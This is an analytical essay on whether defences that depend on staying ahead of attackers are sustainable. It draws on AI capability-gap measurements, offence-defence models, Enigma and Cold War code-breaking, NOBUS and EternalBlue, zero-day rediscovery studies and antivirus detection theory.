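# The cost of sustaining a permanent capability lead as a defensive strategy

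## What a capability lead is and when a defence depends on one

A capability lead is the amount by which one party's best ability exceeds everyone else's. Governments and companies have long used such leads for protection. An intelligence agency may leave a weakness in place because it believes no other country can use it, a practice American officials call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". An antivirus company tries to recognise malicious programs before they spread. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic organised a coalition of technology and security firms, Project Glasswing, around a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Some AI safety plans go further and rely on a protective AI, a system that detects, blocks or repairs harm done with other AI systems.

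But attackers improve too. The dispute is over whether a defender can stay ahead for as long as attackers keep improving, and at what price. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, described trying to stay more skilled than determined attackers online as a "treadmill" that AI has just made faster, and judged that the approach has a limit.

### Measuring a lead

A capability lead is usually measured in time. If one country breaks a code in January and another breaks it in June, the second is the follower and the lag is five months. One can also measure a lead by level (how much better the leader performs on a given day) or by cost (what each side pays for the same result). A follower may gain the capability by imitation, theft or independent discovery.

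AI is a good example because outsiders regularly measure the gap. The developers of the strongest models keep them closed and sell access. Open-weight models trail behind them. Anyone can download, run and alter these models' parameters, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the two kinds between January and late May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The gap in capability over the same period averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

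The four-month estimate depends on how Epoch AI defined catching up. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring an outright higher score lengthens the gap to six months. Companies also hold back some of their best models, which may make the true lead longer. If the field doubles its speed, a leader who stays four months ahead will be ahead by twice as many points. The lead in months usually matters more to a defender, because it limits how much preparation is possible.

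A model that trails the frontier can be much cheaper to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But on tasks that the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek $0.28, a roughly 45-fold difference. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) points out that a cheap, less able model may prevail where the volume of attacks and defences decides the contest.

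*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to explain why followers catch up and why the leader often stays ahead anyway. It treats a system's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that its developer spends on computing, *p* = *f*(*i*), where *f* rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. The spending needed to reach a given performance therefore falls, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given budget also rises, for the biggest spender as well as everyone else, which the paper calls the performance effect. In this model, a rich leader can stay ahead indefinitely if performance has no ceiling, even though each of the leader's capabilities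 eventually spreads.

Whether a capability lead helps a defender depends on what the attacker needs. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to disable a power grid needs only a certain level of capability, and the leader's progress beyond that level does not take it away. Toner grants that the leader can, to some extent and in some cases, use its better model to defend against weaker ones. Much of the case for a permanent lead depends on how many such cases there are.

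### What an attack costs, and what protection costs

The offence-defence balance is the ratio of the cost of an attack to the cost of protecting against it. It is separate from a capability lead, which compares two parties rather than two tasks, and either can change without the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state must invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million in defending itself. The balance is 3:1, which favours defence. At 1:3, the attacker could win with a third of the defender's budget.

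Garfinkel and Dafoe then show how much the single number leaves out. They let *F*(*A*, *D*) stand for the success an attacker can expect after spending *A* against a defender who has spent *D*. The balance is the smallest *A* that brings a chosen level of success, divided by *D*. (They print the fraction the other way up, so a larger figure means an easier attack.) This ratio can change as *D* grows. For example, a defender who can only afford a wall along half the border gets little protection, because the attacker can go round it. Doubling the spending closes the border and far more than doubles the protection.

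They find a similar pattern in a model of attacks through zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed; NIST, the American standards agency, also counts hardware flaws. As both sides spend more on finding these flaws, the attacker gains at first, but the defender gains later, once it has covered most of the places where an attacker could get in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that companies must invest in defence. The largest technology companies are more likely to do so than the "trailing-edge" organisations in the paper's subtitle.

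Differences between targets make a single ratio even more misleading. The Course Correct, an essay series on the offence-defence balance, describes a hypothetical country that wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbour. The attack costs three times as much as the defence, so the ratio is 3:1. If the country wants the whole territory instead, the neighbour has to spread its small population thin, and the ratio drops to 1:1. Against a different neighbour with an exposed coast, it is 1:2. An average of the three ratios would describe none of these wars. Computer security has the same problem with more kinds of target, from defence ministries to individuals with a phone. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs have differed by six orders of magnitude.

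New tools do not reliably move the ratio in the defender's favour either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds vulnerabilities, which can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them.

### Three kinds of defence

A lead-dependent defence works only while the defender is more capable than the attacker. For example, a cashier who checks banknotes by eye can catch forgeries only until forgers print a note good enough to fool her. The shop then buys a machine to check the notes, which works until forgers can fool it too.

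A structural advantage is protection that holds even against an equally capable attacker, because attacking takes far more effort than defending. For example, lengthening a door's keypad code from four digits to six gives the owner only two more digits to remember, but raises the number of possible codes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. A burglar as clever as the owner still has to try them. The longer code protects only against guessing, so a burglar who watches the owner type it needs just one attempt. Designers of encryption use the same imbalance between attack and defence when they choose key lengths.

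Denial keeps the means of attack out of other people's hands, as a pharmacist does by releasing certain drugs only on prescription. The defender must control the supply but does not need a capability lead. For AI, Toner describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down the parameters of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse. She objects that building dangerous AI takes less and less of what is being controlled, as if a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect control over development and spread to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Even so, denial can lengthen the time others take to catch up, and it is often what sustains a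 lead.

A defender with a capability lead can still be unsafe. A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw, and it protects only the users who have installed it. The time between a fix becoming public and users having it is called the patch gap. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an example from the Firefox browser, whose developers had found and fixed a number of flaws and published the fixes, but had not yet shipped them to users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, although it trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months. Users were exposed even though the developers had found the flaws first. The difficulty may go deeper in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior model could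 not protect against a weaker one.

A defender can also be safe while less capable than its attackers. Lohn observes that programmers can formally prove some software to be secure, and that not even a superintelligent AI could break such software directly. A small firm that runs it may be years behind its attackers in every skill and still be safe from direct attacks on it. Attackers can still target the assumptions behind the proof, such as reliable hardware, but the defender has less to guard. People also treat encryption as a structural defence, but Lohn notes that most encryption in use today has no such proof and that experts simply believe it is hard to break.

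### A head start and a permanent lead

A head start is a temporary lead that the defender uses to prepare before others catch up. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and would use it for such things as helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security or stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic. AISI likewise treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to act.

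A defence depends on a permanent lead, rather than a head start, if it stops working once others reach the leader's current capability. A hospital that has replaced its vulnerable software by the time others catch up no longer needs anyone to be ahead, at least for the flaws it has fixed. But if a defence relies on the leader's newest model to intercept attacks made with older models, the leader must already have a more capable model when others catch up, and must do the same each time they catch up again.

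A head start can be too short. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, then found a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026. Large organisations can easily take longer than that to replace equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may not be enough, particularly if several new threats come at once. Still, a head start only has to last until a definite piece of work is done, so one can estimate its cost in advance.

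### The argument against a permanent lead

The case against relying on a permanent lead has five premises. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. **The field keeps improving.** The relevant evidence is the record of what attackers and their tools could do from one year to the next, and any sign of a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. Near a ceiling, followers close the gap and the lead shrinks.

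2. **Followers reach any given capability after a lag, at falling cost.** Measured lags and the price of repeating an earlier achievement both bear on this, as do histories of how long secrets lasted. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

3. **So the defender must keep advancing.** This is an inference, and it applies to lead-dependent defences only. One tests it by looking at defences whose owners stopped advancing, and seeing which of them went on working.

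4. **Each advance costs more than the last.** Here one needs spending set against progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. A rising bill is not enough by itself, since a company may be buying larger steps, or more of them, or serving more customers.

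5. **No defender can pay a growing cost for ever, and one lapse can be enough.** The claim about money turns on whether the defender's income grows as fast as the cost. The claim about lapses turns on the record of what single failures have led to. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from an American security think tank, states the usual view that defenders must secure a vast area while attackers need to succeed only once. Lohn lists that argument alongside one that pulls against it, that an attacker must often get through several defences in a row and a slip at any of them can end the attack.

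If all five hold, a defence that needs a permanent lead will eventually fail. They do not determine when it will fail, and a defender who could count on fifty years before then might reasonably accept the risk.

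## Signals intelligence: how long secret leads last

Signals intelligence means intercepting and reading other people's communications. Governments have done it for more than a century, and they have declassified enough records to show how some secret leads ended and what it took to regain them.

Code-breakers are technically attackers, because they try to get past the encryption that defends another party's messages. But states use the results largely to defend themselves. For example, a navy that can read the orders sent to enemy submarines can steer its merchant ships around them. This makes the ships safer only while the navy's code-breakers keep their lead over the enemy's code-makers.

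The reversed roles matter most for cost. Good encryption gives the sender a structural advantage, and changing a cipher usually costs much less than breaking the new one. A defender whose task is easier than the attacker's could therefore expect to spend less on holding a lead than the code-breakers did. But defenders can lose a lead in the same ways, and they too cannot control when the other side will improve.

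### The fourth rotor

In the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered their radio messages on the Enigma, a machine whose wired wheels, called rotors, replaced each letter with another and turned as the operator typed. Sender and receiver set up their machines identically from a secret list, so a code-breaker who owned an Enigma still had to find that day's settings.

Poland had the first lead. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history from the US National Security Agency, recounts how Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the Enigma's rotors in the 1930s. By 1938 they had a machine that could find the settings in two hours or less. Then the Germans added two rotors, so that operators chose three out of five. The Poles worked out the new wiring too, but their machine, which linked six copies of the Enigma, would now have needed sixty, more than Poland could manage.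 In July 1939, with a German invasion looming, Poland shared its results with Britain and France.

Britain built a new machine, the bombe, to a design by Alan Turing. It tested settings against a crib, text that the code-breakers guessed was in the message, and discarded those that were inconsistent with it. Captured rotors and keys also helped, and by June 1941 Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, was reading German submarine (U-boat) messages without delay. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* reports that the Admiralty could then route many convoys around the 20 or so U-boats in the North Atlantic.

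Using the lead put it at risk. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that they were sinking fewer ships and suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. The British had tried to prevent such suspicion by giving the Germans another explanation before acting on a decrypted message, most often by flying a reconnaissance aircraft over the area. The German High Command assured Dönitz that nobody could break the Enigma, but he was not satisfied and ordered a fourth rotor for the U-boats' machines.

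The new machine came into service on 1 February 1942, and Bletchley Park could no longer read the U-boats' messages. The code-breakers had expected the change and had worked out the wiring of the new rotor in December 1941, after a U-boat mistakenly sent the same message with four rotors and then with three. But the fourth rotor could stand in 26 positions, so a full search took 26 times as long. By Erskine's figures, a typical search would take 442 hours, or 18 days, instead of 17 hours. The Germans had also issued a new edition of the codebook for U-boat weather reports, which deprived Bletchley Park of its cribs.

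The blackout lasted about ten and a half months, until 13 December 1942. It ended because three British sailors had taken the new weather codebook from a sinking submarine, U-559, in the Mediterranean on 30 October. Two of them drowned. With the book's help, the code-breakers found that U-boats left the fourth rotor in a neutral position when they sent weather reports, which made the machine behave like the old one. Erskine judges that without the books from U-559, Bletchley Park could not have regained access before June 1943, if then. A new edition of the weather codebook cut Bletchley Park off again on 10 March 1943, but only for nine days, because the sailors had also brought out a second codebook that supplied other cribs.

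The Allies could not count on capturing a book every time. Wenger, Engstrom and Meader (1944), the US Navy officers in charge of the American response, wrote in *Bombe Project History, April 1944* that they had needed either 26 times as many bombes or a bombe that ran 26 times as fast. They chose the faster bombe, and when they asked for money in September 1942 they called the project a gamble, because the design might not work and the Germans might change their procedures again. They then started production against the engineers' advice, before anyone had developed a satisfactory version of one vital part. The first two experimental machines ran in May 1943, fifteen months after the fourth rotor came into service. Some keys from that summer still took up to 26 days to find, but from September the Allies generally found keys within 24 hours.

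The US Navy eventually built 121 of these bombes. *Meader/Postwar Report, pages 13-20* puts the first contract at $4.6 million for 103 machines, or about $45,000 each including development, and the second, which ran to July 1945, at $2.5 million. The laboratory that did the work, in Dayton, Ohio, had 425 naval staff and 782 civilians at its peak in 1943, according to Dayton Codebreakers' *Personnel numbers* (1945). After the machines moved to Washington, each group of four needed four operators and a supervisor on each of three shifts, which implies about 450 people for all 121. Britain built about 70 four-rotor bombes, but they were unreliable. In the spring of 1944 it had 18 and kept an average of three running. Bletchley Park's staff grew from 130 in 1939 to nearly 10,000 by 1945, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018).

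Not all of this effort went into countering one rotor. Bletchley Park worked on many other ciphers, and by April 1944 the American bombes were spending about 45% of their time on non-naval problems. Still, the Germans had added a thin extra rotor to each U-boat's machine and issued some new codebooks, while the Allies had to invent and mass-produce a new kind of bombe.

The Allies had to keep working even after they succeeded. In April 1944 Wenger and colleagues were already designing a different machine, because they expected further German changes that might make the bombes less useful. They wrote that such changes could come overnight, and that machines took so long to build that work had to start before anyone clearly understood the problem. The Allies kept this up until Germany surrendered, but they needed the lead for a few years rather than permanently, and in wartime they could spend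 almost whatever it took.

The losses caused by the intelligence blackout are hard to isolate. U-boats sank 216 ships off the American east coast between January and March 1942, but the United States had not yet organised convoys there or darkened its coastal cities, and German code-breakers were reading the cipher the Allies used for convoys. For part of the war, each side could read some of the other's ciphers.

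### The Soviet changes of 1948

After the Second World War, American code-breakers turned to the Soviet Union and for a while did about as well as they had against Germany. According to *The Korean War* (2005), a history of signals intelligence before that conflict, the US Army's code-breaking agency could read enciphered messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. During 1948 it lost the ability to read any of these ciphers.

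*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995), a once-secret history written for the NSA, dates the turning point in American code-breaking against the Soviet Union to 25 August 1948. On that day the Americans intercepted an order from the Soviet general staff to send encrypted messages only by landline. Soviet radio links went off the air one after another, and each came back with new systems and procedures. The losses came over several months, and code-breakers came to call them "Black Friday".

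Nobody has established why the Soviets acted when they did. Johnson thinks a leak very likely contributed. William Weisband, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in 1934, worked for the Army agency and almost certainly gave Moscow information that helped it fix its ciphers. But the Soviets may also have learned about the ciphers' weaknesses from captured German code-breakers, or may simply have been improving their security. The Americans could not tell at the time, and the Army and Navy accused each other of tipping off the Soviets.

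The United States did not regain this lead quickly. Its code-breakers relied instead on unencrypted Soviet messages, many about the economy and the defence industry, and on tracking Soviet aircraft. In 1956 a committee led by Jack Holtwick, a navy captain, recommended a concentrated attack by computer on the most difficult Soviet ciphers. The computer would cost around $5 million a year, and the NSA would need 900 more people. Johnson comments that sums like these were needed "to offer any chance of success".

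Others doubted that any sum would be enough. The Baker Report of 1958 warned that "no national strategy should be based on the hope or expectation" of reading high-level Soviet codes. It did not recommend giving up altogether, because the Soviets might occasionally make a mistake. A third group, well represented at the CIA, replied that the NSA had too few of the right civilian specialists and too small a budget to find out whether the ciphers could be broken. Ten years after the United States lost its lead, it had more money to spend on code-breaking than any other country, but there was no agreement on whether money would restore the lead.

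The Americans were in a worse position in 1948 than Bletchley Park had been in 1942. Bletchley Park already knew the wiring of the new rotor, and the new machine could still work like the old one, which left a way to break the cipher again. The Soviets replaced their systems one after another and moved traffic off the radio, so the Americans could not intercept it.

### Four ways a lead ends

A leader can lose a secret lead in four ways. Using the lead can expose it, as when Dönitz saw the effects of Allied code-breaking in his own results. Someone can leak it, as Weisband probably did. A follower can copy the leader's method or take over its tools. Or a follower can discover the same thing independently.

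Independent discovery is the hardest of these to guard against, because the follower needs nothing from the leader. Some examples in cryptography can be dated unusually well because the people who made the discoveries in secret later came forward.

Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997. Long before then, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published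 the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had devised one equivalent to Cocks's.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way of attacking a cipher by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted versions. The IBM team that designed DES, a now-retired American encryption standard, knew about the technique by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, confirmed this in 1994, after Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had independently discovered the technique.

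| Discovery | Known in secret | Known in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A practical public-key cipher | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

The value of these leads depended on how their owners used them. GCHQ made little practical use of public-key cryptography before others published it, so it gained little from its lead beyond the credit it claimed in 1997. The IBM team used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to strengthen DES, and that protection remained after the lead ended. When Biham and Shamir published the technique, DES resisted it far better than many other ciphers did.

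### Nobody but us

*Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) describes a dilemma for intelligence agencies, which must penetrate the same technologies they have to protect. Friends and enemies now use the same phones, operating systems and encryption. If the NSA leaves a flaw in Windows to spy on a foreign army, the flaw also remains in the American government's computers. Under NOBUS, the United States would address this dilemma by keeping the weaknesses that it alone could use and trying to close the rest.

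When the Allies could no longer read the U-boats' messages, they lost intelligence, but the loss did not help Germany read Allied messages. Under NOBUS, the United States must also defend against the weaknesses it exploits. When another country learns to use one, it gains a way into American systems, so the safety of American users depends directly on their government staying ahead.

Buchanan traces the American lead to four advantages. The first is geography. About 90% of the world's internet traffic at one point crossed the United States, according to a leaked NSA estimate. The second is commercial, because American companies store much of the world's data and must answer American legal demands. PRISM, a programme built on such demands, contributed to one in seven NSA reports. The third is technical strength, meaning mathematicians and supercomputers, and the fourth is knowledge of particular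 flaws that nobody else is likely to find.

Only technical strength and knowledge of flaws are capability leads, meaning advantages a rival could match by improving. Russia cannot easily reroute the world's cables or compel American companies to hand over data. But such an advantage of position can lose its value even if no rival catches up. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so cable operators and internet companies have much less readable material to give the NSA.

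Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said the agency decided which weaknesses to keep secret by asking who else could exploit them. If using a weakness took "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement, the agency could regard it as NOBUS ("nobody but us") and felt no legal or ethical duty to get it fixed. The NSA could afford such computers. Buchanan puts its budget at more than $10 billion, of which more than $250 million a year went to an encryption-breaking programme called BULLRUN. He also cites an estimate that a supercomputer able to defeat one widely used form of internet encryption would cost several hundred million dollars. Nobody outside the agency knows for certain whether it built one.

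The agency would have to repeat Hayden's test regularly for every weakness it kept secret, because computing keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs four acres of computers in one decade may need only a single room some years later. The agency would also have to guess at the computing power of foreign intelligence agencies, which they conceal. The test gives little reassurance about weaknesses that take knowledge rather than computers to exploit.

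Using a capability also risks exposing it. Internal NSA documents describe the agency's encryption-breaking abilities as costly to acquire and "very fragile". An adversary who learns which systems the agency can break can switch to others, even without knowing how it breaks them. Security companies look for advanced hacking tools and publish what they find, and Buchanan thinks their reports in 2015 and 2016 probably ruined a substantial number of capabilities that agencies had thought were theirs alone. The FBI has dropped some prosecutions to avoid revealing its techniques to the defendants. Buchanan therefore advises the United States to save NOBUS capabilities for when it needs them most. Using them sparingly prolongs the lead but reduces the protection it provides.

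### Juniper and EternalBlue

Juniper makes networking equipment, and its customers included AT&T, Verizon, NATO and the US government. In 2008 an unknown party changed Juniper's software, making it vulnerable to a back door, a hidden means of decrypting messages. The NSA had earlier placed that back door in an encryption component that the US government certified as secure. Many people assume that the NSA was also behind the change at Juniper, although the company denies acting at the agency's direction.

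In 2012 someone else, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, took over the back door by replacing the values that controlled it with their own. The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that this took very little work, since everything else was already in place. Within two years the same party or another had added a hidden password that gave complete control of the equipment. Juniper disclosed the problem in December 2015. If the usual account is right, the NSA had the back door to itself for four years at most, and Juniper's customers were then exposed to someone else for about three years.

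The newcomer needed only enough skill to find the finished back door and take it over. To create it, the NSA had needed enough influence over the American standards process to become the sole editor of the component's specification. Few foreign governments are trusted that much, and Buchanan doubts that Russia or Iran could have done the same. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, wrote that the case should end the NOBUS argument for good.

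EternalBlue was an NSA tool that leaked. It used a flaw in Windows to spread quickly between computers on a network, and one employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". The NSA reportedly kept the flaw secret for five years instead of telling Microsoft. Staff understood the danger, and one said that the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable if the tool got into the wrong hands.

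In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish material taken from the NSA. Someone, probably the agency itself, warned Microsoft of a flaw in Windows, and the company released a fix in March 2017. In April the group published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited the flaw. In May, about two months after the fix, attackers used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers that were still unpatched, forcing shutdowns throughout Britain's National Health Service.

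The people who attacked the hospitals did not need to be nearly as good as the NSA at finding flaws. A rival usually needs years to build up the skill, money and equipment behind a capability lead, but a stolen tool gives a follower the result immediately. A single leak can also end many leads at once. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a collection of CIA hacking tools for a wide range of software and devices, and Buchanan considers their NOBUS value gone. He does not conclude that the NSA was wrong to keep EternalBlue. One employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and outsiders cannot weigh that against the damage.

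### How often others find the same flaw

An agency that keeps a zero-day to itself risks someone else finding it. Two studies published in 2017 estimated how likely that is.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. These exploits are working tools for using software flaws that are not publicly known. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public. A flaw stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. In a typical stockpile, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year.

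For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected more than 4,300 reported flaws from developers' records for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL, and counted how often a second party had independently reported the same flaw. They estimate that a second party independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. On Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

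Part of the difference comes from what each team could see. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign agency found one of the flaws and also kept it secret, the flaw still looked undiscovered, so 5.7% is better read as a minimum. Herr and colleagues could see private reports to developers, so they counted duplicates that never became public, but they too missed anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. Their count was also limited because people generally stop reporting a flaw once the developer has fixed it.

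The flaws also differed. Many researchers search popular browsers and phones for flaws, often with similar tools and sometimes for a reward, so they are likely to find the same ones. The RAND collection consisted of flaws that skilled specialists had found and thought worth turning into working exploits, and these were probably harder to find. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should therefore ask which group it resembles. The RAND figure may well be the better guide for an obscure flaw in a rarely examined product, and the other figure for a flaw in a popular phone.

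Even the lower rate adds up quickly across a stockpile. If an agency holds 20 flaws, each with an independent 5.7% chance of rediscovery a year, the chance that at least one becomes public within the year is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69%. At a 15% rate, it is about 96%. The agency may not mind much, since it still has most of its collection, but one rediscovered flaw can be enough to harm the people who use the affected software.

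Both studies use data from 2016 or earlier, when people did most of the searching for flaws. Herr and colleagues found that the rate of rediscovery had generally been rising, reaching 19.6% in 2016. It would probably rise further if many parties now searched the same software with similar AI models, although developers would also find and fix flaws sooner.

### Leads that lasted

Some leads lasted for decades. In 1946 American code-breakers began to read fragments of messages that Soviet intelligence had sent during the war, in a project later called VENONA. They worked on the messages until 1980. Each translation took about a year of one person's work, but the project led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, and to the British diplomat Donald Maclean.

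VENONA continued despite a serious leak. Kim Philby, the British liaison officer assigned to the project, was a Soviet agent, and he warned fellow agent Donald Maclean, who fled. Moscow could warn its spies and change its codes, but it could not re-encrypt messages the Americans already had on file. All the readable messages that revealed spies in the United States dated from 1946 or earlier. The lead lasted because Moscow had no way to protect those messages, whereas an attacker who is still active can usually respond.

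The Enigma story also shows that a large organisation can keep a secret. Thousands of people worked on the bombes, and their work stayed secret until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer, published an account. Officers told the women who ran the American machines that talking about them would be treason and that they would be shot for it. But the Allies lost the ability to read the U-boats' messages twice in just over a year, even though it was still secret that they had broken the Enigma.

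Differential cryptanalysis may have stayed secret longer than EternalBlue because its use exposed it less. The designers of DES used their knowledge once, to strengthen a cipher, and never had to show it to an opponent. The NSA used EternalBlue in operations over several years. A lead that protects people from active attackers is more like EternalBlue in this respect, because it has to be used against those attackers repeatedly.

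The public record also probably makes leads look shorter than they are, because it consists mostly of leads that ended or that their owners chose to reveal. The RAND collection is a partial exception, because it included flaws that were still secret. Buchanan accepts that the NSA may have replaced the NOBUS capabilities it lost, but he sees no way for outsiders to know without another leak like that of Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed NSA documents in 2013. Even Johnson's history of the early Cold War is still missing passages that the NSA removed before releasing it.

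The owner of a secret capability may know that it still works, but cannot be sure that nobody else has it, because a rival who finds the same weakness also has good reason to keep quiet. An agency can therefore keep leaving a flaw open because it believes nobody else can use it, long after that has stopped being true.

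## Malware and antivirus: the cost of answering each new attack

Malware is software that harms the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords, sending spam or locking files until the owner pays. Antivirus companies have been trying to detect it since the 1980s, and malware writers have kept changing it. There is far more public evidence about this contest than about signals intelligence. Researchers can collect malware from different years, test an old detector on newer files and count what it misses. They have also estimated how much criminals earn and how much everyone else spends on protection.

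### From signatures to machine learning

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, short patterns taken from known malware. An analyst studied a new virus, chose a pattern and sent it to customers. Signatures are quick to check and cause few false alarms, but they detect only malware that someone has already studied. Malware authors responded by varying their programs' code without changing its behaviour, so analysts needed a new signature for each version.

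Antivirus companies then began judging files by their behaviour. They run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no damage, and watch what it does, so changing the malware's appearance no longer hides it. But running files is expensive at scale, and a test may reach only part of what a program can do, as Kamol, Lopez and colleagues note in *McNdroid* (2026). Some malware also behaves harmlessly while it is being watched.

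The third step was machine learning. A company trains a detector on many files it already knows to be harmful or harmless, and the detector learns the features that distinguish them. It can recognise malware that no analyst has seen, if the malware resembles the training examples. Malware authors kept changing their programs, and they could also check whether detectors caught them. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites evidence that they often test early versions against public scanning services before release.

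VirusTotal, the best-known of these services, scans each file with many antivirus products. It handles about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues. That figure includes all submissions, many of them harmless, not just new malware, but the volume shows why companies automated the work.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. By a virus he meant a program that infects others, which it does by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes an altered one, into their code. (The name came from Len Adleman, one of the inventors of the public-key cipher.)

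The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a detector could correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the result predicts. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector labels it not a virus, the program infects other files, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

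Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) reaches the same result through the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. The proof takes any program, prevents it from changing real files, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program is a virus exactly when the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that this is impossible.

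Cohen extended the theorem to detection by behaviour, and also showed that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks, such as recognising malware that waits for a particular trigger.

The theorem shows that every detector must fail on some program, but a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Its maker can also choose which errors to accept. A company could eliminate missed viruses by flagging every file, or false alarms by flagging none, but companies look for a tolerable balance between the two.

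The theorem also does not prevent a defender from restricting what programs can do. Evans gives the example of a system that redirects all of a program's changes to temporary copies of files and then discards the copies. No virus can spread to permanent files, and nobody has to decide which programs are viruses. But useful programs cannot save their work either, so a practical system would have to allow some changes and block others. Cohen thought that the only provably safe policy was isolation, with no sharing between users, and that this was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work.

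Cohen observed that every virus can be caught by some detector, and that every detector can be evaded by some virus. A defender who relies on detection therefore never finishes the work, although the attacker never wins permanently either. The proof does not establish how much it costs to keep going.

### 125 lines against 10 million

The best-known comparison of attackers' and defenders' effort comes from Peiter Zatko, a hacker who joined DARPA, the American defence research agency. He analysed 9,000 malware samples and found that they averaged 125 lines of code, while the most sophisticated protective software had about 10 million, according to VentureBeat's *Why security vendors can't keep up with malware authors*. Communications of the ACM reports that he dated the 10 million figure to 2005 and applied it to a typical "unified threat management" suite, which bundles several kinds of protection.

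According to a 2011 CNAS report quoted in *Some quick notes on the CNAS report* (Aitel, 2011), security software had grown from several thousand lines of code to nearly 10 million over twenty years, while malware had stayed at about 125 lines. If lines of code measured cost, this would be strong evidence that defence was becoming unaffordable.

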